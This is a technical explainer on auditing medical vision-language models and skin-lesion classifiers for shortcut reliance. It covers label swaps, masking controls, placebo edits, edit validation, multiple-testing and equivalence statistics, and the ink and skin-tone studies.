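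Neither rate is very informative alone. LLaVA-Med-7B has a perfect UAR because all its answers were "yes". A model that guessed "yes" or "no" with equal probability would have an OFR of 50, higher than Qwen3-VL-32B's, but it would also change half its answers under the same-label swap, so its SSP would be zero.

Results for Mistral-Small-4-119B show why the same-label swap is needed as a control. The model changed 15.0% of its 800 correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when the label stayed the same. The interval for the 1.4-point difference includes zero, so there is no good evidence that its answers follow the finding. Without the control, the 15.0% could be mistaken for modest use of the finding. Gemma-4-26B also changed many answers under the same-label swap, but it changed more than twice as many when the label changed.

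Random variation probably doesn't explain Mistral's changes. Each system happened to receive 88 pairs of X-ray and finding at least twice with identical input, and Mistral's answers were consistent for all 88. Mistral seems to respond to the images, but mostly to something other than the finding.

Lotfinia and colleagues class Mistral as "unstable", but its probabilities probably do depend a little on the finding. When they compare X-rays with and without the same finding, the AUROC for Mistral's probability of "yes" is 56.9%, where 50% is chance. With 50 X-rays of each kind for each of 13 findings, the standard error should be about 1.6 points, so chance alone would rarely produce that figure. The dependence doesn't show in Mistral's answers because it says "no" more than 90% of the time, so an auditor who can read probabilities should use them.

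### What a system can score without the image

The text-only systems show how often a model can answer correctly from the question alone. MedGemma-27B-text, a multimodal model run without an image, was right on 55.3% of the questions it answered. Mistral (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med (47.9%) scored lower, although both received the X-rays.

The text-only model's advantage came from answering "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. On the 452 questions where the finding was present, it scored 91.8%, and it beat Gemma by 4.5 points on those both answered. On 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, it scored 46.4%, while always answering "no" would have scored 53.6%. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also compared balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, for the 1,976 questions that need the image. Gemma scored 63.4% and the text-only model 53.0%.

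Removing the image as a control mostly measures a multimodal model's default answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that had followed the labels said "no" whenever they answered, so their accuracy was the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. Gemma often declined to answer, responding 1,562 times that "there is no chest". A large fall in accuracy after removing the image can therefore come from a model recognising that the input is not an X-ray.

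### What a swap cannot show

The opposite-label swap avoids this problem because the replacement is a real X-ray. But it can't show which feature of the new X-ray changed the answer. Each question contributes one replacement with the finding and one without, so SSP, written as a proportion, is also

$$\text{SSP} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{finding present}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{finding absent})$$

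over the replacement X-rays. This is the association from the first section, with *f* = 1 for "yes". Since the question is fixed, a value above zero shows that the image affects the answer. It doesn't show that the finding does, because X-rays with and without the finding differ in other ways. If patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, a model that looked only for the drain would do well on the swap.

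Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacements only on the label, so the other findings, the medical devices and the view could all vary. The view matters because hospitals often X-ray sicker patients with portable machines, which usually take the image from front to back. On the 680 questions where all three X-rays had the same view, the four systems that follow the labels had SSPs of 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on the full set. Part of the original score may therefore reflect the view, though the smaller set may also contain a different mix of findings.

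### Covering the region a radiologist marked

A second test targets the finding more directly. Radiologists had drawn a box around the finding for the 452 questions where it is present. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the box and counted how many correct answers changed. For comparison, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size, either in a far corner or at a matched position, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side of the chest.

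| System | Box covered | Matched position covered | Corner covered | Box minus matched (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 18.2 (13.5 to 23.7) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% | 19.8 (15.1 to 24.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% | 4.0 (0.3 to 8.0) |
| Vision-only reference | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3.5 (1.4 to 5.7) |

Covering the marked region changed 17.5% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers, but covering the mirrored position changed 13.5%, so the first figure alone is not clear evidence that the model uses the marked region. The mirrored position can contain part of the finding when both lungs are affected, so this control may overstate the side effects of a black rectangle. Covering a corner of the X-ray probably understates them, because the corner contains little anatomy. Subtracting each control's rate from 17.5% gives a plausible range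 of 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points for the effect of hiding the marked region itself.

The vision-only reference had the highest SSP but changed the fewest answers when the box was covered. It may use evidence spread across the X-ray, or infer the finding from what surrounds the box. Covering the box also left some of the evidence visible. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one box and only one was covered. Two radiologists rated 120 of the boxes, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did. So a small effect from covering the box is weak evidence that a system ignores the finding.

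The systems were less confident in the answers that changed than in those that didn't. For the vision-only reference, mean confidence was 68.7% for correct answers that changed when the box was covered and 91.2% for those that stayed the same. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that high confidence doesn't indicate that an answer depends on the marked region. The warning is fair, but the pattern may come partly from counting changed answers. Log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are 0.8 at a probability of 68.7% and 2.3 at 91.2%. A mask that lowered both by 1 would change the first answer but not the second, even though the region mattered equally to both. Measuring the change in log-odds instead of counting changed answers would avoid this problem.

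### How radiologists did on the same test

Two radiologists read a balanced subset of 200 of the cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. The radiologists certainly used the images, yet covering the box changed only 38.4% of one's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. For the three multimodal models that followed the labels, it changed 20.5% to 27.7%. An auditor who expected a careful reader to change nearly every answer would have misjudged both the radiologists and the models.

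The figures are low partly because the radiologists were instructed to use the rest of the image when a rectangle hid the region they needed. The rectangles could also have revealed the answer to any radiologist who noticed that they appeared only on X-rays with the finding. Adding rectangles to X-rays without the finding would have prevented this.

A second set of 80 cases shows why a test needs some cases where the right answer is "yes" and some where it is "no". The finding was present in all 80. Three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%, while LLaVA-Med, which always answers "yes", scored 100%.

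### Controls for editing a single concept

An auditor can edit one concept to answer the question that a swap leaves open, if they rule out other explanations for the result.

| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| Placebo edit | The model responds to traces of editing |
| Regenerated original | The image generator altered the whole picture |
| Edit matched in size and colour | Any patch of that size or colour would have the same effect |
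| Question about something else in the image | The edit disturbs every answer |
| Check that the edit worked | The concept is still visible, so a lack of change means little |
| Check of the rest of the image | The edit changed another feature too |
| Edited and original versions of the same image | The two groups of images differed from the start |
| Repeated queries | The answers vary at random |
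| Varied prompts | The effect depends on one wording |
| Correction for many tests | One of many concepts passed by luck |
| Equivalence bounds | There is an effect, but the test was too small to detect it |

### Placebo edits and regenerated originals

A placebo edit uses the same tool in the same way but leaves the concept unchanged. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) tested both kinds of edit on two small multimodal models with 99 test items. Erasing the object that the question asked about moved the log-odds of the answer by 2.8 to 3.8. Erasing and refilling object-sized patches of background moved them by 0.32 to 0.41.

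The placebo makes the first result convincing, since editing alone had about a tenth of the effect. But a shift of 0.4 is still enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.60. An auditor who erased a subtler concept and saw a shift of that size would have learned nothing about the concept.

These figures ignore the direction of each shift. If an auditor averages signed changes instead, random side effects tend to cancel, but systematic ones remain. For example, if refilled patches always look slightly blurred and blur always lowers the output, the average will still be wrong. To correct it, the auditor has to subtract the placebo's average effect.

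When a generative model edits an image, it may unintentionally change every pixel. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a common technique that converts an image into the generator's internal code and back. Even with no edit requested, the returned image is smoother and has lost some fine detail. If a skin model relied on fine texture, any edit made this way could change its output. To control for this, the edited image can be compared with a copy of the original that has gone through the generator with no edit requested.

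Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built this control into a whole dataset in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. They wanted to compare ordinary pictures with edited ones that contradict expectations, such as one of a peacock with three legs. They used Google's Gemini to generate or regenerate the ordinary pictures too, so that both groups carried the generator's traces.

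An auditor can also measure the effect of regeneration directly. *PRISM* (2025), which describes a tool for editing medical images, reports that regenerating unedited images hardly changed a classifier's outputs. But another model may be more sensitive to the detail lost in regeneration, so the auditor should repeat the check with the target model.

### Matching the edit

A placebo should match the test edit in everything except the concept. For example, to test whether a model responds to a hospital's marker, an auditor could paste the marker into an image, then replace it with a bright shape of the same size that isn't a letter. If both edits have the same effect, the model is responding to a bright patch.

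*Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) does this for models that steer a robot according to instructions. It applies one edit to the landmark named in the instruction and the same edit to an equally shaped region elsewhere. The effect is the difference between the two responses:

$$E = D^{\text{landmark}} - D^{\text{elsewhere}}$$

where *D* measures how far the edited input moves the output from its value on the clean input.

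Sometimes the matched edit has to replace the concept with another example of the same kind. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, the test edit moves a bird from a land background to a water background, or the reverse. The control moves it to a different background of the same type. Both edits cut out the bird and paste it into a new scene, so comparing them isolates the effect of changing the background type.

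Another control keeps the edited image and changes the question. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 64 photographs that each contain two objects. It recolours one object from red to blue, then asks about each. A model that starts answering "blue" for both has reacted to the presence of blue without connecting the colour to the right object. In a similar check in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erasing an object moved the log-odds of the answer to "indoors?" by only 0.17 to 0.26, no more than the placebo edits moved the answers about objects.

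*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also includes questions unrelated to the edited region, but it appears to count a pair of images as a success only if the model answers correctly for both. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice would then fail, even though the edit didn't change its answer. The share of answers that change would be a better measure of side effects.

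### How often edits fail

Image editors often don't do what the auditor asks.

| Dataset and type of edit | Edits that passed | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all edits | 510 of 936 (54.5%) | Two people |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 120 of 133 (90.2%) | Two people |
| Colour of an animal | 120 of 135 (88.9%) | Two people |
| Direction an object faces | 80 of 158 (50.6%) | Two people |
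| Position of two objects | 80 of 208 (38.5%) | Two people |
| Number of an animal's legs | 110 of 302 (36.4%) | Two people |
| Sun and colleagues, all edits | 2,959 of 5,079 (58.3%) | A multimodal model |
| *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erased objects | 80 of 100 | An object detector |

The criteria for rejecting an edit differ. Wang and colleagues also rejected images with visible editing boundaries or ambiguous answers. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* counts an edit as failed if a detector still finds the erased object, perhaps from a shadow or the surroundings. Still, an auditor should expect to discard a large share of edits, especially those that change numbers or positions.

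Failed edits make a model's reliance on a concept look weaker than it is, because the output should not change when the concept is still present. If a share *s* of the edits works and the rest leave the concept in place, the average measured effect is *s* times the true one. If *s* is 54.5%, a true effect of 0.20 would be measured as 0.11.

Ding and colleagues edit the features that a model cites in its explanations and check each edit automatically. They outline the target region, align the original and edited images, and calculate the share of pixels that changed inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if it changes more than 10% of the pixels inside and fewer than 30% of those outside. Retrying once fixes about a fifth of the edits that fail at first.

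The second limit is very loose. If the target covers 5% of the image, an edit could pass after changing 11% of the target and 29% of everything else, or about 50 times as many pixels outside the target as inside it. The check did better than its limits suggest. On 128 edits, it agreed with one human annotator about whether the edit was valid 89.8% of the time and with another 95.3% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. But a stricter limit on outside changes would be safer for an audit of one small feature.

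Pixel counts also don't show whether the edit produced the right thing. Sun and colleagues ask a multimodal model to rate each edit from 0 to 1, while *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) considers such single scores unreliable and has the model compare the two images side by side and list the differences. A list seems better suited to an audit because it shows what else changed.

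People who check edits shouldn't know what the edit was meant to show. Wang and colleagues had two people answer the question about each picture without knowing the intended answer, and kept a picture only if both gave that answer. The checkers may need a control too. According to the labelling instructions for *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), some of the 180 items are placebos, in which the second image is the first one saved again with no visible change. The placebos measure how often people report a change that isn't there.

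The auditor must also choose which edits to keep without looking at the target's answers, as *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* does when selecting photographs. An auditor who re-examines only the edits that had no effect, and discards the flawed ones, will overestimate the target's reliance on the edited feature. Even with blind selection, the conclusion applies only to images that the editor could change successfully.

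### Pairing, repetition and wording

Comparing each edited image with its own original removes the variation between images, so the test needs far fewer queries. Suppose a model's output varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the outputs for the two versions of an image have a correlation of 0.9. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of 0.13. Comparing two separate groups with the same precision would take ten times as many images.

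Several edits of one photograph don't count as independent evidence. The 2,548 X-ray questions came from 1,608 patients, so Lotfinia and colleagues computed most of their intervals by resampling patients rather than questions. An auditor who makes ten versions of each of 30 photographs should likewise treat the sample size as 30.

Repeating a query shows how much the reply varies by chance. If a generator makes the edits, the auditor should repeat that step too. Ding and colleagues ran their whole procedure five times on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the share of tests it passed had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. Two single runs of the same model would typically differ by several points, so Gemini's three-point lead over the second-best model in their comparison could easily be chance.

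The wording of the question can affect a model's answers more than the edit does. When Lotfinia and colleagues told the models that they were radiologists, the effect of covering the box changed only moderately, from 29.8% to 28.2% for Gemma and from 17.5% to 22.4% for Qwen. A shorter question without the instruction to answer in one word disrupted the answers far more. LLaVA-Med had always said "yes", but now only 1.5% of its replies were counted as usable, all of them as "no", because the program that read the replies had taken the "No" from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number". Reading a sample of raw replies would expose an error like this.

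### Testing many concepts

If an auditor edits 20 concepts that a model ignores and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent tests. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0025 for every concept. Lotfinia and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate, as Teneggi and Sulam do. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *s* for which

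$$p_{(s)} \le 0.05\,\frac{s}{m}$$

The auditor then reports the first *s* effects. With 20 concepts, five effects pass if the fifth-smallest p-value is at most 0.0125.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to include every concept the auditor tested, even those that showed no effect. It can't fix edits that change more than the intended concept. If all 20 edits also blur the image and the model responds to blur, all 20 effects may be highly significant after correction, even if the model uses none of the concepts.

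### When can an auditor claim that a model doesn't rely on a feature?

A statistically nonsignificant result doesn't show that an effect is absent, since a small test can miss a large effect. To claim no reliance, the auditor should choose the largest effect that would be too small to matter, called the equivalence margin, and show that the true effect lies between the margin and its negative. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above this range and one to rule out effects below it. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the effect's 90% confidence interval lies inside the range.

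The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. Lotfinia and colleagues used a margin of 10 points when comparing the multimodal models with the text-only model. MedGemma-1.5-4B's balanced accuracy was 4.6 points higher, with a 90% interval from 2.3 to 6.9. This interval excludes zero but lies within the margin, so the model was both significantly better than the text-only model and "equivalent" to it. A 10-point margin is too wide to support a claim that the image makes no difference. Mistral's SSP would count as equivalent to zero with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2.

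If the true effect is zero and the paired differences are as described above, an auditor would need about 390 images for an 80% chance of establishing that the average effect is below 0.02. Halving that margin to 0.01 would quadruple the number of images needed.

The usual confidence interval can be misleading when no answers change. LLaVA-Med changed none of its 1,070 correct answers under the opposite-label swap, and Lotfinia and colleagues report an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. They computed it by resampling, and resampling a list of zeros can only produce zeros. A better 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers tested, or 0.3% here. If an auditor tested only 20 images and saw no changes, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

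Besides statistical precision, the auditor needs evidence that the edit could have revealed reliance, because a bad edit can produce a precise estimate of no effect even when the model uses the feature. The best evidence is a positive control, a model that is known to use the feature and responds to the same edit. When Penzel and Denzler pasted colourful patches onto melanoma images, the networks trained on moles with patches served as this control and responded strongly. Without such a model, the auditor can at least ask the target model whether the edited feature is still there, as with the racket strings in the previous section.

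Because of cases like the detector that responds to wood or a beach, the auditor should also edit features in both directions and in combination, and look at individual images as well as the average. If none of 150 independently chosen images shows a change in output of more than 0.1, the share of images that would is probably below 2%.

With these controls, an auditor could report that erasing the marker changes the probability of "pneumonia" by less than 0.02 on average, for this version of the model, this prompt and X-rays like these.

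## What did interventions show about suspected shortcuts in skin-lesion models?

Multimodal models often answer better when the prompt includes some solved cases, a method called in-context learning that leaves the model's weights unchanged. But Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) found in *BiasICL* that example cases made GPT-4o better at recognising skin cancer on darker skin and worse at recognising it on lighter skin.

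### A gap that appeared with the examples

Xu and colleagues used Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection of clinical photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. DDI groups patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest skin) to type VI (darkest). The test set had 104 images, half of types I–II and half of types V–VI, and a quarter of each half were malignant. The examples came from another 311 images.

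As the number of examples grew, GPT-4o's F1 score rose for darker skin and fell for lighter skin, whether the examples showed only darker skin, only lighter skin or equal numbers of both. Without examples, GPT-4o called lesions malignant about equally often in the two groups. With examples that had the same share of malignant cases for each skin type, it called lesions malignant about 10 percentage points more often for darker skin.

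That shift could account for some of the change in F1. When a quarter of lesions are malignant, a model that calls a random share *q* of them malignant has an expected F1 of roughly

$$F_1 = \frac{0.5\,q}{0.25+q}$$

which rises from 0.22 to 0.27 as *q* goes from 20% to 30%. So GPT-4o could have gained F1 on darker skin without telling lesions apart any better. The test set is also small. Ten points is about five of the 52 images in a group, and each group has only about 13 malignant lesions.

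In another experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed and made malignant cases more common among the examples of one skin type. Most models then predicted malignancy more often for that skin type, with gaps of up to 30 points between the groups. The models had evidently picked up a separate cancer rate for each skin type from the prompt. But this can't explain GPT-4o's 10-point gap, which appeared when the rates were equal. Xu and colleagues did not determine what caused it.

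Adding examples is an intervention on the prompt, so we can infer that the examples changed GPT-4o's answers. The difference between skin types is only an association, because photographs of lighter and darker skin may also differ in lesions, lighting or the marks doctors have drawn on them.

### From "tattoo" to surgical ink

Janizek and colleagues wanted to find out which visual features caused the gap. VCR needs gradients, so they studied an open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, which also did better on darker skin and worse on lighter skin when given examples in the prompt.

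The four VCR runs covered every combination of skin type and prompt (with or without examples). In three of them, the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" or both. Neither concept was significant in the fourth run, which used lighter skin and a prompt with examples.

A reader who took these names literally would have concluded that the model was looking for tattoos and bleeding under the skin. The images that scored highest for both concepts showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often mark a lesion before a biopsy, so ink is a sign that a doctor was already suspicious. Janizek and colleagues predicted that adding such marks to an image would have these effects:

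| | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin (I–II) | "Malignant" becomes more likely | No effect |
| Darker skin (V–VI) | "Malignant" becomes more likely | "Malignant" becomes more likely |

### Four purple dots

To test this, they had Google's Gemini 3 generate close-up pictures of healthy skin of both types. They made ten slightly rotated, shifted and cropped copies of each picture and compared versions with and without four purple dots in random positions. This gave a two-by-two design, skin type by dots, which they ran with both prompts. The prompt with examples contained 16 DDI photographs and their diagnoses, 4 malignant and 12 benign, balanced by skin type. The outcome was the change in the mean log-probability of "malignant":

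$$\Delta = \overline{\log p(\text{malignant})}_{\text{dots}} - \overline{\log p(\text{malignant})}_{\text{no dots}}$$

The results matched the prediction in all four cells of the table. This is better evidence than a single confirmed effect, because the prediction included a case where the dots should have no effect. If any purple patch disrupted the model, we would expect an effect in all four cells. Poor visibility doesn't explain the exception either, since dark purple stands out more on light skin than on dark skin.

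### Ink, or just dark spots?

The pictures contained no lesions, yet the prompt ended with "this lesion is", so after the edit only the dots could be taken for a lesion. OpenFlamingo may have treated the dots as ink, or as dark moles, which would be reasonable grounds for suspicion. The lack of an effect on lighter skin doesn't rule out the mole explanation, because 12 of the 16 examples were benign and may have led the model to treat a dark spot on light skin as harmless.

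Janizek and colleagues used only one shade of purple for their dots. Dots of other colours would help to separate the two explanations. Brown dots of the same size and darkness would show whether any dark spot has the effect, and other ink colours would show whether the model responds to ink in general. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), annotators traced the ink in a large collection of magnified skin images. The ink was typically black, purple, green, red or blue, and was sometimes on the lesion itself. A better test would add ink beside the lesions in existing photographs, so that the model had something other than ink to diagnose.

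Each dot had a radius of 30 pixels. Four dots would cover up to 23% of the picture if drawn on the final 224-by-224-pixel image, but about 1% if drawn on a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel original. At 23%, they would be a much cruder edit than a surgeon's pen mark.

Another weakness is that the outcome measure ignores the probability of "benign". On blank skin, for example, the model might give "malignant" a probability of 0.10 and "benign" 0.30, with the rest going to other words. If the dots make the picture look more like one of a lesion, both might double, to 0.20 and 0.60. The log-probability of "malignant" would rise by 0.69, although "benign" would still be three times as likely. The difference between the two words' log-probabilities would not change.

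The claim that the dots matter in one cell but not in another needs a direct comparison of the two effects. Suppose the dots raise the log-probability by 0.30 on darker skin and 0.15 on lighter skin, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. The true standard errors could be up to about three times as large if the analysis counted the ten copies of each picture as independent.

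### Does ink explain the original gap?

Even if OpenFlamingo relies on ink exactly as predicted, ink explains the effect of the examples for at most one of the two skin-tone groups. On darker skin, the ink dots mattered both with and without examples, so ink doesn't explain why the examples improved performance there, unless the size of the dots' effect changed. On lighter skin, the examples may have stopped the model from using ink as a helpful clue.

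Ink's usefulness as a clue depends on how often it appears on benign lesions. DDI contains only biopsied lesions, which doctors mark whether or not they turn out to be cancer. *Global Saliency* (2019) reports on another collection, 12,563 clinical photographs with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. Ink appeared in 58% of the melanomas, 48% of the moles, 74% of the basal cell carcinomas (a common skin cancer) and 58% of the seborrhoeic keratoses (a harmless growth). Telling melanomas from moles by ink alone would give a balanced accuracy of 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. If DDI is similar, losing this clue would reduce a model's accuracy only slightly.

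Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the example images for one skin type than for the other. That is plausible for OpenFlamingo, because the commercial models readily learned separate cancer rates from their prompts. It fits GPT-4o less well, because GPT-4o's gap also appeared when all the examples showed the same skin type, so there was no difference between types to learn.

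To test this directly, an auditor could also add ink to the benign examples, or remove it from the malignant ones, and see whether the model's response to ink changes. The auditor could then erase the ink from the DDI test images and see whether the performance gap shrinks.

### Faces, scalps and wires

VCR also listed concepts for a larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, prompted with examples. The concepts that lowered the probability of "malignant" included "collar", "neck" and "teeth", whose top-scoring images showed faces and necks, and "hair", which picked out scalps in particular. Janizek and colleagues predicted that the model would be less likely to answer "malignant" for pictures of faces and scalps than for plain skin, and both differences were significant.

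These tests are weaker than the dot test because they compared different images instead of two versions of the same one. The paper also describes the images inconsistently, as a separate set of generated pictures of faces and necks in the main text but as patches of skin pasted onto faces and scalps in the appendix. A picture of a face differs from a close-up of skin in framing, lighting and the amount of skin shown, and a pasted patch may have visible edges. Any of these could affect the output.

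Janizek and colleagues write in their discussion that "identical lesions" got lower predictions on faces and scalps, but they report in their appendix that the generated skin contained no lesions. A model asked to complete "this lesion is" for a face without a lesion might give less probability to both "malignant" and "benign". The tests support the narrower claim that the kind of picture changes the output. Pasting the same lesion, at the same size, onto a face, a scalp and a forearm would test the claim about identical lesions.

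A model that responds to body site isn't necessarily using a shortcut. Some skin cancers are more common on certain parts of the body, and a doctor may take that into account. The response is a problem if it is stronger than the real difference in risk or in the wrong direction.

For chest X-rays, Janizek and colleagues gave OpenFlamingo-4B 200 normal and 200 abnormal images, and "wiring" was one of the top concepts for "abnormal". The highest-scoring images showed pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other devices. They call this an "obvious shortcut", because a device shows that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. But they report no test in which they added or removed a wire, so the shortcut remains a hypothesis. The question's wording also makes the result harder to interpret, since a person could reasonably call an X-ray with a heart pump in it abnormal. A first test could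 erase the leads from some X-rays and, as a placebo edit, an equal area of background from others. It would be better to ask the model about a specific disease than whether the X-ray is abnormal.

### From OpenFlamingo to GPT-4o

OpenFlamingo-3B stood in for GPT-4o because its performance changed in a similar way. Two models can show the same pattern for different reasons, and the similarity here is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears because both results come from the same dataset, DDI. If DDI's pictures of lighter skin include lesions that are easy to misjudge after seeing examples, both models could show the gap even if only one of them, or neither, used ink.

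Adding balanced examples to the prompt had opposite effects on two large commercial models. Without examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro called lesions malignant about 20 percentage points more often on darker skin, and the examples reduced this gap slightly. GPT-4o showed the gap only when the prompt included the examples. There is therefore little reason to assume that a small open model uses ink as GPT-4o does.

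The dot test doesn't need gradients, so it would work on GPT-4o, but Janizek and colleagues ran it only on OpenFlamingo-3B. Running it on a commercial model would take a few hundred queries, or more if the interface returned only text. Xu and colleagues tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a result for that version might not hold for later ones.

The dot test shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that a result from one prompt holds for another. OpenFlamingo responded to the dots when tested on lighter skin without examples, but not when the prompt included the 16 examples. Another set of 16 might give a third result. Xu and colleagues' prompts also differed by including several test images in each query, so GPT-4o's answer about one lesion could have depended on the others.

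### Ink on real lesions

The evidence about ink is better for ordinary image classifiers, which learn to output only a diagnosis. Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 lesions (23 malignant and 107 benign) with and without surgical markings. *OASIS* (2026), a paper on generating artificial skin artefacts, recounts that the markings changed a neural network's malignancy scores and increased its false alarms for melanoma. Because the two photographs in each pair show the same lesion, this design avoids the main weakness of using dots on blank skin.

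*Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) later reused these pairs to measure how well several training methods reduce a classifier's dependence on markings. An auditor could also use them to test a multimodal model, just by submitting both photographs with the same question. *Skin Deep Unlearning* also pasted digital rulers onto the unmarked photographs, citing a study in which Winkler and colleagues found no significant difference between pasted rulers and real ones. That finding gives some support to digital edits in general, though it may not hold for ink markings.

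Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, used an image generator to add one artefact at a time to skin images, so that each image could be compared with and without the artefact. Across three public collections, melanoma classifiers were more sensitive to ink markings, rulers and patches than to other artefacts. Together with Winkler and colleagues' photographs, these results are strong evidence that ink can mislead classifiers trained on skin images. They also make it more plausible that OpenFlamingo relies on ink, but OpenFlamingo learned from general images and text and may have acquired its response to purple dots in some other way.

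Some researchers deal with the problem by keeping ink out of the pictures. For *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study at several hospitals, dermatologists were told to avoid skin markings when photographing lesions. This protects the study's accuracy figures from confounding by ink, but it also means they can't be used to predict what the classifier would do in a clinic where doctors mark the skin first.

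### An audit that generates its own edits

The ink, face and scalp tests each began with a named concept. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, worked in the other direction. They let a generator find changes that alter a classifier's output, then asked dermatologists to name them. They audited five skin-lesion classifiers, including two from smartphone apps. For each classifier *f*, they trained a generator *G* that takes an image *x* and a target output *c* and returns an edited image, called a counterfactual. The training rewards three things:

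1. The edited image looks real to a second network, which tries to tell generated images from photographs.
2. The classifier's output for the edited image, *f*(*G*(*x*, *c*)), is close to *c*.
3. Running the generator again, with the original output as the target, approximately restores the original image.

The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph. Two dermatologists, who didn't know which was which, compared thousands of these pairs and wrote down every difference they saw. Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and the darker version was usually the "malignant" one, as a dermatologist would expect. The classifiers also responded to things outside the lesion, such as hair, brown spots and how pink the skin looked.

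A difference between the images in a pair doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it, because the generator can change several things at once and only their combined effect has to reach the target. DeGrave and colleagues altered the generator's training to reduce irrelevant changes. But they also lowered the weight on restoring the original image from 100 to 3 to make the differences large enough to see, which may have let some irrelevant changes back in.

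They therefore tested colour separately, by shifting it in all 20,260 images in a collection of magnified photographs. Pinker images made DeepDerm more likely to label lesions benign and another classifier, Scanoma, more likely to label them malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. DeepDerm's mean output fell by as much as 0.17. This is convincing evidence that both classifiers rely on colour balance, and an auditor could repeat the test with queries alone. Most of the other attributes were not tested this way, because no available tool could reliably change them one at a time.

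In pairs made from ordinary clinical photographs, darker background skin was associated with "malignant" predictions for all five classifiers. This resembles GPT-4o's behaviour when given examples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of skin tone. DeGrave and colleagues note that their generator may mix skin tone with lighting. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) describes the same difficulty in photographs, where recorded colour depends on the patient's skin, the lighting and the camera settings. The same difficulty applies to Janizek and colleagues' generated images, since the lighter and darker ones may differ in more than skin tone.

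Ink wasn't among the ten most common differences for either kind of photograph. This is compatible with the other studies, because an attribute's rank depends partly on how many images it is relevant to and on what the generator tends to draw. DeGrave and colleagues warn that their audit reveals little about features that are rare in the images, such as coloured patches. A classifier could respond strongly to ink even if few of the generated pairs differed in it, but adding ink to every image would reveal that response.
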